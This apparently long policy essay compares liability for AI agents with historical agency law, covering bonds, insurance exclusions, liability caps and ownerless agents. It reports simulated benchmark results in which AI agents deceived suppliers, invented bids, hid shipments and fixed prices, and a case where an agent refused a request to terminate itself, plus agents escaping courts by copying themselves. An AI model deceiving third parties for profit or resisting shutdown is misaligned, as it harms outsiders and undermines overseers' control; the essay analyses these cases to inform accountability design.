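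Outsiders also need to judge how well a developer monitors its own models. A developer that reports on its own monitoring can choose what to publish, so readers could judge it too favorably, as historians did James Phipps before one of them used William Baillie's private letterbook.

A person harmed by an AI agent may have trouble seeing any records, since the logs usually belong to the firm they want to sue. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that firms facing liability might discard their logs or store them where nobody can piece them together.

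### No wages, property or career

A servant of the East India Company could lose his post, his private trade and perhaps a bond. An AI agent has none of these to lose, so in the honesty condition both B and V are zero, and even certain detection would not deter it. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who say that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize".

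But the agent often has nothing to gain from misconduct either. Claudius did not profit from giving away metal cubes. Anthropic suspects that Claudius's training to be helpful made it do business like a friend who wants to be nice. Kolt argues more generally that human agents often fail through disloyalty, whereas AI agents often fail through incompetence. A required price check could have shown Claudius what the cubes cost, which a bonus would not have done.

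A developer might try to build an agent that valued its own money, so that it had something to lose. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, thinks this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Private trade supports his point, because it made dismissal a real threat to Company servants but also gave them new reasons to cheat.

Even without wages, a target can influence an AI agent much as an incentive would. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids while reaching a record balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three newer models deceived suppliers, though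 none formed a cartel.

| Model | Average final balance, starting from $500 | Conduct towards suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival bids |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories and misstated agreed terms |

Like the factor who sent his company cloth he had taken from weavers by force, these agents harmed outsiders and increased their principal's profit. A principal who looked only at the bank balance would have been pleased with them. This was a simulation, and the same models might act differently in a real business. Still, a firm that tells an agent to maximize profit should probably check how the agent does it.

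### Dismissing a model

The usual reply to the argument about wages is that the law doesn't need to deter the software itself, because it can make developers and deployers pay, and they can change the agent's instructions, retrain the model or withdraw it. The East India Company's directors had no comparable way to change a factor's habits.

Andon Labs' tests suggest that developers can change this behavior, but the change may not last in later models. Earlier Claude models had used deception and sought power over competitors. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no such conduct in Opus 4.8, although the model still fixed prices to some extent. The old tactics returned in Fable 5, which falsely told one supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a rival business dependent on it for stock.

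Opus 4.8 also made less money than Andon Labs expected from a new model based on its earlier results, so a shopkeeper who cared only about profit might have preferred a less honest model. But dishonesty did not always lead to higher profits, as Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers and still earned less than Opus 5.

Liability could make honesty more profitable, but only if enough victims claim. Suppose an agent's lies cost 100,000 suppliers $50 each, or $5 million in total. If only one supplier in a hundred discovers the lie and recovers the loss, the firms behind the agent pay $50,000. They would not spend $1 million on retraining to avoid that. A regulator, or a lawsuit on behalf of all the suppliers, could increase what the firms owe enough to make retraining worthwhile. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that firms might respond by dividing an AI system among different companies or countries to reduce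 their liability.

Dismissal also works differently when many agents are copies of one model. A merchant who dismissed a dishonest factor might find an honest one next, but a bakery that replaces its purchasing agent with another copy gets the same faults. The developer has a much more powerful remedy, because it can correct or withdraw every copy at once, but withdrawal could leave 100,000 bakeries without a purchasing agent. Kolt notes that shutting down AI agents may be too disruptive where a lot depends on them. The threat of withdrawal is therefore least believable for the models that people rely on most.

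Kolt also raises the possibility that capable agents will resist being shut down. A *Fortune* journalist asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control to a human, and it refused. This is weak evidence of resistance, because an agent that serves customers would be of little use if it shut down whenever one of them asked. It would have been far more worrying if Andon Labs had tried to switch Vendo off and failed.

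Reputation is in one respect more informative for AI agents than for people, because a test of one agent is evidence about every copy with the same setup. A medieval merchant who heard that an agent in Palermo had cheated learned about only one man. But Claudius kept its name while Anthropic changed its model, tools and instructions, so its results in the first phase would have been a poor guide to the second. A buyer therefore needs to know which version the tester used, and with what instructions.

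Reputation could influence how an AI agent behaves even if the model itself doesn't care what anyone thinks of it. Kolt cites Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, who argue that the producers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to their reputations and could train their agents accordingly. But a producer mostly needs a good reputation with its customers. A bakery may be happy with an agent that gets cheap flour by lying to the mill, and the mill has no say in which agent the bakery uses.

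## Can bonds, insurance and caps cover harm by AI agents?

The mill cannot choose the bakery's agent, but it can ask whether anyone has set aside money to pay for the agent's mistakes. The East India Company required bonds from its clerks, and in 2026 several groups of researchers proposed bonds for AI agents.

### Bonds for software

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes Recourse, a system for agents that change other firms' databases, code or cloud services. The agent's operator, or an outside surety, locks a bond in a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that releases money under fixed conditions. The terms state in advance what the agent may change, how to repair a mistake, which losses the bond covers and the most it will pay. If a permitted action goes wrong, the operator must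 first try to repair the damage. The customer can then claim for any remaining loss.

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes 10,000 of a customer's records, and a backup restores all but 200. If the terms set compensation at $10 for each record that isn't restored, the customer gets $2,000.

How easily the customer gets paid from the bond depends on who signed the record of what happened. If the database provider signed it, the bond pays unless somebody challenges the claim. If only the operator's own software signed it, the claim goes to an arbitrator.

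The system relies on outsiders to catch false claims. A challenger puts up a deposit. He loses it if he is wrong and wins the claimant's deposit if he is right. If both deposits are $100 and checking the claim costs $20, a challenge is worthwhile only for someone more than 60 per cent sure that the claim is false. If checking costs $100, a challenge is never worthwhile, so small false claims could go unchallenged.

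In simulated database accidents, Recourse left about half as much harm uncompensated as a system that only checked permissions and repaired what it could. An ordinary escrow account, in which a trusted company holds the money, did equally well, so the blockchain helps only if the customer doesn't trust whoever would hold the bond. Recourse is still a prototype on a test network.

Recourse excludes leaked data, irreversible payments, damaged reputations and physical harm. These exclusions make the remaining losses much easier to prove, whereas a great weakness of the East India Company's bonds was that losses were hard to prove. But the exclusions would leave out the rival bakery, which lost its credit when an agent lied about the bakery's finances.

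In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose the *Agentic Risk Standard* to protect the person who hires an agent. If the agent only has to produce something, such as a report, an escrow account holds its fee until someone has checked the work. If the agent handles the customer's money, the customer can also pay an *underwriter*, who promises to cover stated losses and may require the agent's provider to post collateral. The evidence for this scheme also comes from a simulation. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) would have providers register promises that their agents will not break stated policies, much as a Company servant signed a covenant. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit computing time instead of cash.

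The legal scholar Eric Alston wants bonds to cover outsiders as well. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026), an agent would need a bond to get the credential that lets it operate on a platform. The platform would hold the money and take it automatically when a defined event occurred. The proposal is meant for cases where an agent's owner is anonymous, penniless or out of reach, or where many agents together cause harm although each looks innocent by itself. Some blockchain networks already confiscate deposits from participants who break their rules.

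A forfeited deposit does not compensate anyone until somebody works out who lost what, which is hardest for this kind of scattered harm. Alston also thinks a bond could influence the agent directly, because the penalty is immediate and comes out of resources the agent controls. That is plausible for an agent whose goal is a larger bank balance, but such an agent would also look for harmful ways to profit that do not trigger the penalty. Alston expects agents to adapt in this way and declines to recommend an ideal bond.

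Bonds also tie up a lot of money. Recourse requires a bond large enough to pay the maximum on every action still open to a claim. An agent with 1,000 open actions and a $2,000 maximum on each needs a $2 million bond, even if nearly all of them go well. An insurer needs much less, because it can use one reserve for many customers who are unlikely to claim at the same time.

### What insurers cover and exclude

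Many American businesses may have had insurance for AI agents without knowing it. The standard policy against claims by outsiders, *commercial general liability*, did not mention AI, so it could cover an injury that an AI system caused.

In January 2026, Verisk, whose ISO forms many insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) prints Verisk's description of them. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under a separate policy section on products and completed work.

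Verisk's exclusions for generative AI apply to practically any agent built on a language model. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which covers systems that are trained on data and have the "ability to create content or responses". The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for any use, deployment or development of AI in policies that protect directors and professionals.

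A founder of Testudo, which sells AI insurance and so stood to gain from the Verisk exclusions, predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would adopt them immediately. In July 2026, a Verisk executive who helped write the exclusions still did not know how many insurers had done so. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests that a firm's other policies, such as cyber or property insurance, could pay when an AI failure interrupts its business.

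Most cyber policies are written to cover a particular security event, such as an intruder stealing data, so they may not cover money an agent loses while using access that its owner gave it. Rooprai and Saini (2026) report in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording, and that Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell cover for specific AI risks.

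One of the first insurance policies written specifically for AI agents goes on sale on 1 January 2027. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), an "AI Incident" triggers coverage, such as when an agent exceeds its authorized scope, acts without a required approval or produces inaccurate output. The policy covers some of the business's own losses as well as claims against it.

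The bakery's three accidents show how the policies differ.

| Accident | General liability policy with CG 40 47 | Cowbell policy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders peanut flour and a customer has an allergic reaction | Excluded | May pay, because it lists bodily injury from an agent's actions |
| The agent tells suppliers that a rival is going bankrupt | Excluded | Unclear, because the announcement does not list defamation |
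| The agent orders 4,950 unwanted sacks and the bakery loses $39,600 | Not covered even without the exclusion | May pay if the agent acted without a required approval |

A bakery that never told its agent to ask before large purchases might therefore have more trouble claiming for the flour than one that had set a limit.

*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that brokers will sell Cowbell's policy on a *non-admitted* basis. This usually means the state has not licensed the insurer for that business, and that the state's guarantee fund will not pay claims if the insurer fails.

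Insurance can make a business less careful, especially if it also pays fines, as Cowbell's insurance may where the law allows. An insurer can counter this by charging careless customers more or by supervising their agents. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor its clients' agents, block bad actions and bear some of the remaining risk. Harbor would lose money if it monitored badly, so it would have a better incentive to do the job well than the Royal African Company's surgeons had.

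Testudo's policy was to cover firms that use AI systems but not, at first, the developers who build them or firms that customize them. An insurer that covers only users can encourage them to set spending limits, but has much less influence over the model they all share.

### One fault, many claims

Marine insurers could rely on most shipwrecks being separate events, although a war or a hurricane could destroy many ships at once. Businesses that use the same AI model are more likely to suffer losses together, because a faulty update can reach all of them on the same day and a trick that works on one copy of the model may work on the rest.

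An insurer might cover 10,000 bakeries, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $10,000. The average cost is $1 million a year whether the losses are independent or come from one shared fault, but the shared fault is much riskier for the insurer.

| | Independent losses | One fault hits every bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Claims in most years | $0.8 million to $1.2 million | $0 |
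| Claims in the worst year of a hundred | About $1.2 million | $100 million |
| Share of claims a $1.5 million reserve could pay in that year | All | 1.5 per cent |

If losses are independent, the insurer can charge each bakery a little over $100 and almost never run short. But it could look very profitable for decades and then fail if the bakeries are exposed to a shared fault. Past claims would give it little warning, because it can't estimate the size of the first shared failure well from a period without one.

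Real losses would fall between these extremes, since bakeries use different settings and some would notice the fault in time. But even if only half of each bakery's risk came from a shared fault, the insurer would still face a $100 million loss about once in 200 years.

*Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* (Heine and Quintavalla, 2023) describes a related *network risk*. AI systems that learn from one another and trade shares could make investors' losses more correlated and worsen a financial crisis.

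An insurer can spread its customers across several models, limit its coverage on any one of them, or buy its own insurance from a larger company. These methods work less well if most businesses depend on a handful of developers. Munich Re estimated the global cyber insurance market at nearly $15 billion in 2025. A fault that cost 1.5 million businesses $10,000 each would cause $15 billion in losses.

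### The digital peculium

As an alternative to insurance, the law could limit claims to a fund the owner had set aside for the agent. The technology lawyer Andrew Katz proposed this in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), borrowing from the Roman peculium. Ugo Pagallo later considered a similar "digital peculium" in *The Laws of Robots*.

Under Katz's scheme, an owner could register an agent and put money in a separate fund, backed by a bank or insurer. The owner's liability would normally stop at the value of the fund. An owner who didn't register would probably be strictly liable for everything the agent did, which would give owners a reason to register.

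The register would show who owned the agent, how much was in the fund and how much of it earlier deals might use up. If an agent had a $50,000 fund and had already made deals that could cost it $30,000, a mill could see that only $20,000 was free. A Roman supplier had no such record, so he could not easily tell how large the peculium was or how many other creditors were waiting to claim on it.

Katz would deny the cap to owners in cases of fraud, or where dangerous goods caused death or injury. At first an owner would probably have to deposit the whole fund. Once an insurer understood the agent's risks, it could cover part of the fund for an annual fee, and the owner could deposit less.

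Heine and Quintavalla find the idea fascinating but warn against treating the peculium as the whole of Roman law. The praetors offered six remedies, three of which made the master liable without a fixed cap. In the case of the bakery's flour order, the outcome would depend heavily on which remedy a court borrowed.

| What the bakery did | Roman action | What the mill could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered this particular purchase | *Quod iussu* | The full price |
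| Appointed the agent to buy its supplies | *Institoria*, or *exercitoria* for a ship | The full price, if the order fell within that job |
| Gave the agent a $5,000 fund and let it trade | *De peculio* | Up to $5,000 |
| Gained from a purchase it had not authorized | *De in rem verso* | The value of what it gained |
| Knew how the agent was trading with the fund | *Tributoria* | A share of the trading fund, on equal terms with the bakery |

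Heine and Quintavalla conclude that modern law should also offer several remedies, but they deny that Rome provides a blueprint. Historians disagree about the order in which the Roman remedies appeared, so it is unclear whether the praetors began by protecting masters, through limited liability, or by protecting the people who dealt with slaves. Heine and Quintavalla think it would be reasonable to start AI agents with limited liability, so that owners could experiment without risking bankruptcy. But that requires deciding who should pay for the experiments, and the order of the Roman remedies is too uncertain to settle that question.

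They also stress that AI systems differ from slaves, who were persons able to think and feel. The law treated slaves as things for their owners' convenience, so the history is not a model of justice. Slaves also had a strong reason not to waste the peculium because, as Katz notes, they commonly bought their freedom with money from it. A digital fund can pay the mill, but nothing comparable makes the software careful with the money.

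### Could a court arrest an AI agent?

A peculium needs an owner to put money into it. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. They expect such cases to become common, since owners can also use anonymous companies to hide their identities.

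Leibo and colleagues would make an ownerless AI agent a legal person so that a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software. They draw on the action *in rem*, which let a court arrest and sell a ship when its owners were out of reach. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can grant separately, so an agent could face penalties without having a vote or being conscious.

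*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) disputes the comparison. Courts have heard cases against ships and casks of wine without giving either legal standing. The ruling in such a case, called *in rem*, binds everyone with an interest in the object. On this view, the law could let victims claim an agent's assets without making the agent a person.

In practice, it is hard to find something to seize when an AI agent causes harm. A court can seize a ship because it is in one place at a time, and somebody will usually pay for it. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that AI agents have no bodies and can copy, split and merge. If a court deletes one copy, another can carry on elsewhere under a new name. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a company that closes to escape its debts and reopens as a new one.

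The software may also be worth very little. Nobody will pay much at auction for a copy of a model that anyone can download for free. A developer's secret model could be very valuable, but it belongs to the developer, whom victims can find and sue anyway. An ownerless agent's own money is a better target, but if the agent has $3,000 and has caused $100,000 of harm, its victims will recover only 3% of their losses.

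Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest that agents be required to register before doing business. A court could then take away an agent's registration, and with it the right to trade. This would stop a registered agent from doing more harm, but it would compensate the victims only if the agent had also put up money to register. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose an "A-corp", a corporation with a lasting legal identity that could hold assets and be liable for harm. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, objects that an A-corp presupposes a human owner, which an ownerless agent lacks. The system that makes the decisions may also differ from the entity that loses the money.

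Pearson considers requiring ownerless agents to hold their own capital. This requirement would deter an agent only if it had a lasting identity, valued money and faced a court that could take its money. An agent would also need to earn money before it could register, so it would already have been operating outside the system. Pearson also takes up Shruti Rajagopalan's suggestion, drawn from the law of the sea, that computing firms and banks could treat an unregistered agent like a ship without a nationality and refuse to serve it.

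*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes keeping ownerless agents from operating. An agent without a clear owner could not register, and an agent whose owner disappeared would lose its authority when its credential expired. This would handle an owner's death as long as the agent depends on services that check credentials. Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, makes the same point about capital requirements, which reach only agents that rely on lawful infrastructure. An agent running on private hardware and paying in cryptocurrency could escape both the credential checks and the capital requirements. Its victim might have less to seize than someone whose boat was sunk by a ship, who could seize the ship.

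### Should owners have a cap?

As in shipping, the usual arguments for a liability cap are that it encourages investment and makes insurance easier to sell. But insurers already limit what they will pay under a policy. Without a legal cap, an owner could still buy $1 million of cover and remain liable for the rest, so the cap mainly determines whether the owner or the victim bears losses above it.

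The investment argument for caps has a similar weakness. Limited liability already protects the shareholders of a small AI company. A cap helps most when the company has enough money to pay more than the cap, so it would help a rich developer far more than a start-up with no money.

As with ships, a low cap on liability can make harmful agents profitable. Suppose an agent earns its owner $50,000 a year but has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $5 million of harm. The average harm is $100,000 a year, twice what the agent earns. If liability stops at $1 million, the owner pays an average of $20,000 a year and keeps $30,000, while victims bear the other $80,000 of harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as an incentive to find and test for risks before release, and this cap leaves the owner with only a fifth of that incentive.

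Abolishing the cap would not help if the owner had only $1 million, because a court could not collect the rest. Compulsory insurance would help more. If the law required $3 million of cover and the premium matched the risk, the owner would pay at least $60,000 a year and would do better to switch the agent off. Victims would get $3 million instead of $1 million, even if the law capped claims at $3 million. Giving owners a cap in exchange for buying that much cover would resemble the bargain in the 1976 shipping convention, which raised the limits but made the caps harder to break.

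The required cover could also be too high. Pearson compares capital requirements to a tax that can push activity towards less regulated places. The amount should depend on what the agent can do, because a $3 million policy might be reasonable for an agent that controls machinery but absurd for one that books restaurant tables.

Giving injured people first claim on the money, as maritime law does, would help when they compete with unpaid suppliers. That seems fair if the suppliers could have checked a register like Katz's before giving credit. But priority doesn't make up for a low cap. If injured customers are owed $5 million and the policy pays $3 million, they still get only 60 per cent.

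Denying the cap to reckless owners is harder. The shipping rules suggest that a test of what the owner knew discourages him from looking for faults, while a test of conscious recklessness lets a careless owner keep the cap. A better rule would make the cap depend on steps a court can check, such as running specified tests, setting spending limits and keeping logs. An owner who skipped them would be liable in full, whatever he knew.

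Even then, full liability could leave victims worse off if the insurer refused to pay for reckless conduct and the owner had no money. British law deals with a similar problem in compulsory car insurance by generally making the insurer pay the victim, even when it could refuse the driver's own claim. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the driver.

These rules would work best for separate accidents. If one faulty update harmed the customers of 10,000 firms, an insurer might be able to pay only 1.5 per cent of what it owed, even if each victim had first claim on a policy. Regulators could limit how much an insurer covers on any one model, but some firms might then be unable to buy the insurance the law required. Developers could instead contribute to a shared fund after a large failure, though careful developers would then pay for a careless competitor's mistake.
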